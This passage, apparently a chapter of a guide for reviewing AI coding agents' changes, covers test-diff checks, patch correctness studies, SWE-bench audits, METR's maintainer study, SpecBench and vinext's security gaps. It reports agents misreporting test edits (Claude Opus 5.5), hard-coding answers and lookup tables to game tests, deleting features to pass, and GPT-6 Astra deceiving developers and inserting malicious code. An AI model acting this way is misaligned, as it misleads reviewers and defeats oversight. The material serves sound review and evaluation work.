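Reading the test diff is the step a busy team is most likely to hand to an agent. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the risk with a constructed case. A test file for a school programming exercise required two different answers for the input 900, so it always failed. A senior engineer loosened the check to accept either answer, in a commit he described as a correction to the worked answers shown to students. Claude Opus 5.5 then had to tell the release owner whether the tests were in order. It noticed the loosened check but still reported that nobody had changed the tests. The release owner could have seen the changed line herself in the test diff.

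The test diff is no help against special-casing, so the fifth step depends on how well the detectors work. Gabor and colleagues compared three of them:

- Edit detection caught only Gemini CLI, which deleted the test script in six cases, apparently to tidy up, and changed it in one. Its solution was correct every time. The detector missed every hard-coded answer, because those were in the solution file.
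- Held-out tests let through three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions and flagged a few honest ones that had missed an unusual case.
- GPT-5, acting as a judge, found every known case on the problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm. There were only 12 known cases across all the problems, however, and nobody read every solution that the detectors had passed.

Ghosh also found this: a model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the log caught 27. Asking the agent for a final report helped too. Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 special cases while working, but they named the special case in every report Ghosh asked for.

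All of those were single-function puzzles. When Zhong and colleagues had models judge transcripts of cheating, they caught 86 to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench, where a change can span several files. One judge accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving compatibility with older versions, although the code did the opposite of what the task asked. Most pull requests are more like SWE-bench tasks than puzzles, so a team should expect a judge to miss a good deal of cheating.

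### Running old and new tests on old and new code

When a change touches both code and tests, there are old and new versions of each, so there are four combinations to run. The build that decides whether the change can merge normally runs only the new tests on the new code, the combination the agent has been working to make pass. Running the other three takes little more than computing time. On the search page, where the test query has 41 results, they come out as follows.

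| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old test** | Passes: the caption reads "1–20 of 41" | Fails: the caption reads "1–21 of 41" |
| **New test** | Fails: the page has 19 results | Passes: the page has 20 results and the caption contains "of 41" |

Running the old test on the old code gives a baseline. If the test had already failed there, its failure on the new code would not count against the change.

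When the old test fails on the new code, the cause is either a regression or an intended change in behaviour, and somebody has to check the request to find out which. This request was about a missing result, and a page of twenty results should still show "1–20", so the failure is a regression. The minimal edit would have passed the old test, and the agent would have had no reason to change that assertion.

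A new test for a repair should fail on the old code, because it has to detect the fault. The Qwen Team applies this rule when it builds training tasks, keeping a set of tests only if the set fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. The search page's new test meets the rule, but only because of its first assertion, which counts the results. On the old code, that assertion fails and stops the test before it checks the caption. When run separately, the caption assertion passes on both versions, whether the caption is right or wrong. It therefore helps to run each changed assertion separately.

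The results are harder to interpret in other cases. A test for a new feature may fail on the old code only because it calls a function that did not exist yet, and that failure doesn't show whether the test checks the function properly. When programmers restructure code without meaning to change what it does, the new tests should pass on both versions. If a new test fails on the new code, the test itself may be wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to catch wrong fixes, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the correct fix too.

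Existing tests that pass on new code are reassuring only if they run the changed lines. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines agents changed in Java projects, but only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

Special-cased code can get through all four runs. If the new code recognised the query "tea" and produced the right page only for that query, the old test would still pass on it and the new test would still fail on the old code. The check also misses the search page's other three faults, because neither version of the test tries another page size, measures the wait or sets `preview`.

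### When a test edit is legitimate

Some test edits are necessary because the requirement may have changed, the test may always have been wrong, or the feature it checked may be gone. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs in which programmers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject correct solutions. Under a flat ban on editing tests, an agent given such a test could not both write correct code and pass. The agents in *EvilGenie* hard-coded answers most often in this situation.

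Suppose the request for the search page had also asked for the caption to read "1–20 of 41 results". The old test would then fail on correct code, and the proper edit would replace one exact caption with another. But the old test also fails on the faulty change, so the failure alone doesn't show whether the code is correct. The person who judges the edit has to know what the caption should say, and should be able to work it out from the request without running the new code. If the expected value is copied from the program's output, the test would accept even a wrong caption such as "1–21 of 41".

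The new test should also be as strict as the old one. In the school exercise, the engineer was right that the test needed correcting, since the answer for 900 is 784 and one of the two assertions required 576. The correct edit would have required 784, but his accepted either answer. Also, only the curriculum board had the authority to change that file. It therefore helps if whoever is responsible for the behaviour approves any change to the expected result before anyone checks whether the new code meets it.

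An agent may also delete a feature along with its tests, and then no remaining test fails. This is acceptable if someone asked for the feature to be removed. If nobody did, the deleted tests may be the only sign of the removal to a person who reads just the test diff.

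## What a passing test suite shows

A change that passes every test in an intact suite gives the expected result on every input the tests use, at least in the respects they check. It may still be wrong elsewhere. Researchers were examining this problem in automatically written patches before coding agents existed, and in an early careful count, very few of the patches were correct.

### Patches that passed by deleting code

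Before language models could program, tools for automated program repair fixed bugs by trial and error. GenProg, one of the best known, altered a faulty program in many ways, ran the test suite on each version and kept a version that passed. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives correct output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it repairs the bug.

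| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that amount to a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

All 588 patches officially passed their tests, but 407 of them gave wrong output on the tests' own inputs. Faults in the test scripts let these patches pass. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a patch that ruined the image could still pass. For the programming language PHP, the script that tested each patch was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

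Only 12 of the 181 plausible patches were correct, and 163 only removed functionality. In a common case, the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so removing the feature made that test pass. One patch removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff and reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, which was at least as good as any of the other tools.

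Better tests did not help GenProg produce correct patches either. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced no patches.

The chance that a passing patch is correct depends on how often its author writes correct patches, as well as on the tests. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If one in 100 of the author's patches is correct, about 20 wrong patches pass along with it, and a passing patch has roughly a 5% chance of being correct. If 70 in 100 are correct, six wrong patches pass with them, and the chance is 92%.

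GenProg was close to the first case. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) describes its correct patches as sparse among more abundant wrong ones that also pass. Today's coding agents are much closer to the second case, but an agent that revises its code until the tests pass is also trying one candidate after another, and each attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they had but failed others.

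### How often agents' passing patches are wrong

The best evidence on agents comes from SWE-bench, where the agent does not see the tests that decide whether it has resolved an issue. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests and looked for cases where an agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. They found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

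One example came from seaborn, a charting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in either of two columns, x and y. In the benchmark's test, values were missing from both columns in the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately, which worked in the test because the columns stayed the same length. The patch passed but did not resolve the issue, because the function stopped with an error if a value was missing from only one column.

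Later researchers searched for such cases more aggressively. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that creates plausible but wrong patches and then writes tests to reject them. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) report in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that these tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that a similar audit of that set rejected 26.8% of the passing patches.

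These percentages could be too low or too high. The new tests can miss faults, as the old ones did. They can also reject a correct patch, because a request often leaves some behaviour open and the developers' fix is only one way to meet it. Wu and colleagues therefore want someone to check each difference against the requirement before calling the patch wrong. Even so, a fifth to a quarter is a high error rate for established projects whose own developers wrote the tests.

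### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the people who run these projects would merge the patches that pass. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Five AI models had written them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

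Reviewers disagree with one another, and a strict one might turn down perfectly good work. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had really merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided the AI's merge rate by it:

normalised gap = (grader pass rate ÷ 100%) − (maintainer merge rate ÷ 68%)

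The grader is SWE-bench's automated test suite. Every human patch passes it, so its pass rate is divided by 100%. Both rates cover all attempted tasks, and a patch that failed the grader counts as one the maintainers would have rejected.

The gap between the grader's pass rate and the maintainers' merge rate averaged 34.9 percentage points, or 24.2 after normalisation. These figures imply that about 58% of the patches passed the grader and about 23% would have been merged, or 33% after normalisation. Before normalisation, then, the maintainers would have merged about four in ten of the passing patches, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones. METR concludes from these results that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after allowing for noise.

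The 68% is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. By the usual formula for a 95% interval, the true acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but it is positive across both ranges.

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

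- **Code quality.** The code was verbose, or did not follow the project's standards.
- **Broken code elsewhere.** The patch resolved the issue but damaged something else.
- **Failed core function.** The patch did not resolve the issue, or had bugs of its own.

Only the last two are errors that better tests could have caught. Poor code quality does cause problems, but later, when people have to change the code again. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than its predecessor but also had more patches rejected for failing at their core function. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only problem was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Claude models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the researchers as saying that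 basic functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

To check whether the maintainers were rejecting good patches over minor problems, METR counted a patch as a success if its reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that bar. The AI's scores were still only about half of what the grader gave them.

The study has limits as a guide to what a team should merge. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, while human authors normally revise their work. The maintainers had no live automated checks, because the projects' old versions could no longer run them, and knew only that each patch had passed some tests. They may also have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The human fixes for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average,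 so the results are weak evidence about large changes.

No model in the study is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has released several since. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects rapid progress to close even large gaps quickly. There was no sign in the study that the gap was closing yet. The merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, though that difference is only weakly significant and depends on which models are included.

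### Features that work only on their own

A patch of 17 lines leaves little room for parts that do not fit together. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 much larger tasks, each to build a whole program from a written specification. The smallest was a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines, and the largest an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests of single features. Held-out tests then combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test did all three in one query. The measure is simple:

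gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their results on held-out tests differed widely. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores under three methods of searching for a solution. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

The gap also grew with the size of the program. *SpecBench* reports that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The abstract gives the growth as 28 points and omits that it applies to the 90th percentile. The typical gap grew too, but Zhao and colleagues do not say how fast. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

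However, code size is a poor predictor of the gap for any particular program. It accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R-squared = 0.21). Some small programs had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some large ones divided neatly into parts. Size here is also the length of a reference solution for a program written from scratch, not the length of a diff to existing code, so the trend is at most indirect evidence about large pull requests.

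Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap, and one case was clearly reward hacking. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search method discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

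Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, agents had written each feature separately, with no shared record of the information the features needed to pass to one another. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that a join had introduced. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and a conscientious but hurried programmer could make the same mistake.

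Some gap would appear even if the agent took no shortcuts, because a test that needs several features to work is harder to pass. Suppose each feature works in 90% of situations, independently of the others. Tests of single features would pass 90% of the time and tests that combine three would pass 73% (0.9³), a 17-point gap caused only by incomplete features. So the gap is good evidence that visible tests overstate how well a program works, but weak evidence that an agent set out to game them.

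For the person deciding whether to merge, the program is equally broken in both cases, but the remedies differ. Held-out tests and a search for special-casing will expose a lookup table. Incomplete work calls for tests of combinations, and Zhao and colleagues tried showing the agent some of these. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, as we would expect if the agent had lacked only the information. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler task because the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests at once. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

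Tests can mislead people who supervise an agent closely in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed every test in a well-known collection of over 900 C programs used during its development. Zhao and colleagues also ran *SpecBench*'s tests on it, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The original collection contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

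### Tests that reject correct code

Tests also err in the other direction. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tasks whose tests turned down valid solutions. The audit that Rajan cites, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI divides the flawed 59.4% as follows, in percentages of all 138 tasks:

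- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of how the fix was written. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue did not ask for. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

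The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks in the audit. It comes to 82 tasks, so about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be flawed if all the unaudited ones were sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that only 5 to 10% are flawed, while Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare every task's description with its tests and flagged 23%.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. It bases this on two reviews, one in which agents and researchers judged 200 tasks broken and another in which engineers judged 249 broken. Many tests were too strict, but others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this second problem as the most common issue for 9.4% of the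 benchmark.

Aggarwal and Hu tried to find out how many correct patches such tests had rejected. They had a model loosen the tests for the tasks they had flagged in SWE-bench Verified, then reran 2,186 failed patches, and 61% passed. Some of those patches were probably wrong, since loosening a test also lets incorrect code pass. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed.

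METR's result assumes that every patch the grader rejected was bad. METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and they found that the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. The sample was small and not random. If the grader rejected good patches more often than in this sample, the true merge rate would be higher and the gap somewhat smaller.

An over-strict test can also make a pass misleading. GPT-5.2 completed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One test required a parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework in question, so passing the test showed that it had seen the answer.

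In everyday work the problem is milder, because an agent can normally read the existing tests and find out which name they expect. A false rejection also does less harm than a false acceptance, since it usually means another attempt or a few minutes of somebody's time. But it does more harm if the agent responds by special-casing the test, or if the team gets used to accepting changes that fail tests.

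### Line coverage and planted faults

A team cannot look up its test suite's error rate, so it has to estimate how good the suite is, usually from line coverage, the percentage of the program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a sign of a weak suite, because tests cannot find a fault in a line they never run. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises an evaluation of the program-repair tools GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs, in which test suites with higher coverage led to better patches.

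High coverage proves much less, because a test can run a line without checking what the line did. The libtiff scripts ran plenty of code but checked only whether the program finished normally. Coverage measures only the first of two weaknesses that *SWE-ABS* distinguishes: coverage gaps, where no test reaches the changed code, and semantic blind spots, where a test reaches it but accepts a wrong result.

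Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool plants a small fault in the code, runs the tests and records whether any of them fails, then removes the fault and plants another. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests detect.

Suppose the search page has the minimal edit, so its code is correct. The table shows the results of running two versions of the test against six planted faults. Both versions require twenty results, but the loose version checks the caption only for "of 41", while the exact version requires "1–20 of 41".

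| Planted fault | Loose caption | Exact caption |
|---|---|---|
| `end` is one too small | Detected | Detected |
| `end` uses 20 in place of `size` | Missed | Missed |
| `last` is one too large | Missed | Detected |
| `start` adds `page` and `size` instead of multiplying them | Missed | Detected |
| The caption's total counts the page's results, not all of them | Detected | Detected |
| The timeout is 30 seconds | Missed | Missed |
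| **Mutation score** | **2 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

Both versions run every line of the code, so line coverage is 100% for each and does not distinguish them. The team can also use the missed faults to decide which tests to add. A test that requests fifty results per page and checks that all 41 are returned would detect the fixed page size and raise the score to five of six.

On a larger program, a tool might plant 200 faults, of which the tests detect 164. The score is 164 ÷ 200, or 82%. If the 200 are a random sample of all the faults the tool could have planted, the score for the full set probably lies between about 76% and 87%. Somebody then has to check the other 36, because some may not be faults. Replacing `x * 2` with `x + x`, for example, changes the code but not its behaviour, so no test should detect it. If 11 of the 36 are like this, the proper score is 164 out of 189, or 87%.

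The chance that a passing change is correct depends partly on how often its author is right to begin with, as the GenProg arithmetic showed, so a score of 82% does not mean that this chance is 82%. The tests may also catch a different share of an agent's real mistakes than of planted faults, which are slight alterations to existing lines. An agent may leave out a whole case or fail to connect two features, and a tool cannot alter code that nobody wrote. *SWE-ABS* partly avoids this problem by planting entire wrong patches.

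An agent can also raise the mutation score without improving the tests. A test that copies its expected output from the program, even a wrong caption such as "1–21 of 41", will fail after almost any alteration to the program and so score highly. Mutation testing shows whether the tests detect a change in behaviour, but somebody still has to confirm that the original behaviour is correct.

### How much a run of passes proves

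For a program that handles many similar requests, a team can estimate a failure rate directly. It draws requests at random from real use, runs them and checks every result. If the program fails on a fraction p of all requests, the chance that n independent requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect run:

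p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, if the team runs 300 scenarios without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, a perfect run of 300 would happen about one time in twenty. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 passes without a failure, which is feasible when a system can run thousands of scenarios an hour, as StrongDM's can.

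The scenarios have to be independent, because 300 variations on one search are little better than one. They also can't be scenarios the agent has already used to revise its code. If it kept revising until all 300 passed, the perfect run doesn't measure the failure rate, because the agent would not have stopped without one. The lookup-table compiler would have looked almost perfect after such a process. The team needs another 300 scenarios that played no part in the work, and it needs new ones once the agent has used those to fix a failure. Each result also needs a reliable check, as with any test.

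Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. If one visitor in fifty to the search page asks for fifty results per page, a random sample of 300 searches will almost certainly include some of them and expose the fixed page size. If only one visitor in a thousand does, the sample has about a 74% chance of including none. An attacker would choose inputs deliberately, not at random. The agent's change also introduced the `preview` parameter, so no earlier search contains it, and replaying even three million old searches would not expose the condition.

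## Changes nobody asked for and behaviour nobody tested

A test can only check what somebody thought of beforehand, which is why none of the search page's tests set `preview`. Someone asked to fix a missing result would think to check things like the number of results and the wording of the caption, but nothing in the request would prompt them to check that private documents stay private or that slow searches still time out after five seconds. Older tests might check these, but only if an earlier programmer worried about them.

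In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how much of a passing patch its tests leave unchecked. They took 6,728 patches that 18 models had written for SWE-bench Verified, undid one block of changed code at a time and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch could each be undone without making a test fail. A language model then wrote extra inputs to probe most of these blocks, and 89% of those it probed changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error.

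Some of that behaviour may be welcome. The developers' own fixes for the same tasks left a similar share unchecked, about 14%, presumably for good reasons. But a team that merges because the tests pass accepts all of it without knowing which parts it wanted.

Untested behaviour can go wrong in three ways. An agent may make an edit that nobody requested, as it did when it raised the search page's timeout. It may also leave out a protection that nobody mentioned. Suppose it rewrote the `search` function from a description and omitted the rule that hides private documents. No line in the new code would look wrong, and tests that used only public documents would pass. The author of a change, whether a person or an agent, may also deliberately hide a behaviour by making it run only on an input that no test uses.

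### Agents that edit correct code

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested what agents do when there is nothing to fix. She prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects, planted violations of the projects' rules in 25 of them and left five correct. Claude Code, running one of three Claude models, worked on each pull request five times. Its instructions were to review the change, fix any problems the pull request introduced and keep edits minimal. On the five correct pull requests, it did the following.

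| Model | Left the code alone | Edited the code | Deleted the new feature | Mean lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 25 runs | 16 (64%) | 0 | 7.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 (100%) | 0 | 8.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 (80%) | 5 (20%) | 21.6 |

Wynter suggests that the agents took an instruction to fix any problems as a sign that problems existed. A separate AI review did not help. When GitHub Copilot reviewed the same five pull requests and passed its comments to the agent, Haiku and Sonnet each edited code in 12 of 15 runs.

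Five pull requests are a small sample, and "correct" here means only that Wynter had planted no fault. Some of the edits may have been harmless, and she does not say how many broke something. The agents also could not compile the code or run tests, which might have shown them that it worked.

On the 25 faulty pull requests, deletion was more common. Fable removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. The planted fault was usually in a file that the pull request had added, so deleting the file was the quickest way to remove the fault. GenProg's patches had passed their tests in much the same way. The existing tests don't catch these deletions because they predate the feature.

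Wynter repeated the experiment with CodeAssure, a commercial checker that compares a change with a project's rules and flags violations for the agent to see. The checker reported nothing to fix on the correct pull requests, and the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. However, she had changed their instruction to fixing whatever the checker reported, so with no findings they had nothing to do. The result therefore does not show that a checker would restrain an agent told to look for problems, but it does support letting something other than the agent decide whether there is anything to fix.

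The evidence on deletion is better, because Wynter changed only whether CodeAssure warned an agent that had removed a file the pull request added. With the warning on, Fable removed the feature in none of its 125 runs, Sonnet in 2 and Haiku in 7. With it off, the numbers were 17, 29 and 19. The warning applies only to whole files. In 21 of the Python repairs across the study, the agent kept the file but deleted the validation code that was the point of the pull request.

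Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and she tested only small changes. The checker detected all 31 planted faults, while nine free analysis tools detected eight between them. But somebody had written each project's rules into the checker, including the types of rule that the planted faults broke, and the free tools didn't have those rules. A team would have to write its own rules and, as with tests, could write them only for problems that someone foresaw.

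These results matter for teams that use agents as reviewers. The company that He and colleagues studied did so on about 84% of its pull requests. If the reviewing agent can edit the code, it may make changes nobody requested. A team can avoid this by having the agent only report problems. If the agent does edit the code, its edit is a new change, so the team needs to repeat every check.

### What vinext left out

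In February 2026, Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites, released vinext, its version of the Next.js web framework, so that existing Next.js sites could run on different underlying tools. Faulkner, who directed the work, describes it in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*. The AI usage cost about $1,100. He defined a task, had the AI write the code and tests, ran the tests and merged the change if they passed. Agents reviewed the pull requests, and other agents dealt with the comments.

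The week-old vinext project had over 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests, some taken directly from Next.js's own suite, and every pull request also went through a type checker and a style checker. Faulkner regularly corrected the agents when they wrote something plausible that did not match Next.js. He also warned that vinext was experimental and had not yet handled meaningful traffic at scale, although, according to the same post, a beta version of CIO.gov, a US government site, was already running on it.

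Security problems came to light within days. Vercel's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, announced that his company had found seven vulnerabilities, two critical and two high in severity. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports that the security company ran its AI scanner on the code overnight and got 45 findings. Hacktron dropped the minor ones and some false alarms, and confirmed 24 by hand, rating four critical, seven high and the rest lower.

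Both companies had something to gain, since Vercel makes Next.js, the product that vinext imitates, and Hacktron sells the scanner. Their counts total 31, but they overlap and many of Hacktron's findings share a cause, so there were fewer than 31 separate mistakes. The problems were still real. According to Hacktron, Cloudflare fixed them but never acknowledged the reports.

The worst of vinext's flaws let one visitor's data reach another. A web server handles many requests at once and has to keep them apart, but vinext could mix them up and give one user another's session, the record that keeps a person logged in. The tests could not detect this because they sent one request at a time.

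Another finding was that vinext left out a Next.js rule its agents probably never saw. Next.js stores some responses in a shared cache to avoid fetching the same data twice, but it doesn't store a response there if the request carried login details. Hacktron didn't find this rule in Next.js's documentation or tests, and believes it came from past incidents. vinext's caching followed the documented interface, so it could send one user's private data to everyone who requested the same address.

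vinext also changed a default. Next.js applies a site's login check to every address unless the developer restricts it, whereas vinext skipped the addresses that programs use to fetch data. A site that moved from one to the other would have lost part of its protection without any error message.

PentesterLab (2026), which sells security training, calls such protections the scars of mature software. A programmer added each check after someone got hurt, and it now looks unnecessary to anyone who does not know the history. People who use the software normally do not notice the check, so a list of features will not include it and tests of those features will not cover it.

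This may explain why vinext had a problem that the Bun port largely avoided. Sumner's agents translated Bun's source code file by file, so even odd-looking checks were in the code they were translating. vinext's agents worked mainly from the documentation and the tests, where an undocumented check does not appear. An agent that replaces a single function with a cleaner version runs a similar risk, but the diff at least shows the removed lines, and a reader can ask what each one was for.

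None of this shows that agents write less secure code than people do. Hacktron considers first versions by human programmers just as fragile. PentesterLab gives the example of url-parse, a small package for reading web addresses, meant to be simpler than the established ones. In under two years, people found six vulnerabilities in it, all in unusual cases that the older packages already handled. A rewrite can also avoid flaws in the original. When new vulnerabilities in Next.js and React, the library it builds on, became public in May 2026, Cloudflare announced in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) that vinext's latest release had none of them.

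PentesterLab recommends reading the published vulnerabilities of the original software, turning each one into a test and running those tests on the rewrite. This takes little work for a well-known project with a long public record. It cannot find protections that the original developers added quietly, like the caching rule, or undocumented ones in a company's private code. For those, PentesterLab recommends comparing the two code bases side by side and asking whether each difference affects security, which requires somebody to read both.

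### Behaviour hidden on purpose

An accidental fault isn't placed to avoid the tests, so every additional test has some chance of exposing it. But someone who hides a behaviour deliberately can read the tests first and choose to trigger it with an input they don't cover.

The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Let q be the chance that a change contains a particular fault, as the team sees it before testing, and let p be the chance that any one test exposes the fault if it is there. If correct code always passes, then after n independent passes the chance that the fault is there is:

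chance = q(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [q(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − q)]

Suppose q, the team's estimate before testing that the fault is present, is one in a thousand, and the fault affects 1% of searches. By the rule of three, 300 random searches have about a 5% chance of missing it, so if they all pass, the estimate falls to about one in 20,000. If the author of a behaviour has avoided every tested input, the tests cannot trigger it, so p is zero and the estimate stays at one in a thousand however many tests pass.

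Held-out tests help a little because the code's author cannot see which inputs they use. But the author can still hide behaviour behind an input that nobody is likely to test. An agent that writes both the code and the tests, as vinext's agents did, already knows which inputs are tested.

In the XZ Utils compromise of 2024, a contributor who had spent years earning the project's trust hid a back door in a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Neither the project's tests nor its ordinary review caught it. An engineer from outside the project came across it while investigating why logins had become slow.

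There is little evidence that coding agents hide behaviour in ordinary work. The closest comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes invented identities to deceive developers and tried to get malicious code into open-source software. It completed an unauthorised attack of this general kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it reasoned that the action was out of scope but went ahead anyway.

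The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected that the targets were not real. The tasks also involved attacking computer systems, so the rates are very weak evidence of how an agent would behave when asked to repair a search page. The tests do show that a current model can behave this way and sometimes does so without being told to.

A more ordinary warning sign is a pull request that doesn't match its description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents for such mismatches. The score depends on whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed, whether the agent changed the types of file it mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. It flagged 406, or 1.7%. In a sample that two of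 the researchers had labelled by hand, it missed nearly half of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms.

Gong and colleagues then classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, which is a nuisance but doesn't hide any changes from the reviewer. The 22.0% that left out significant changes are more worrying, because the description of the search page's pull request leaves out the `preview` condition in the same way. Reviewers seem to have been wary of the flagged pull requests, and merged only 28.3% of them, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Part of that difference probably comes from unfinished work, because more than half of the flagged pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, whose typical fault was to describe changes it had not made.

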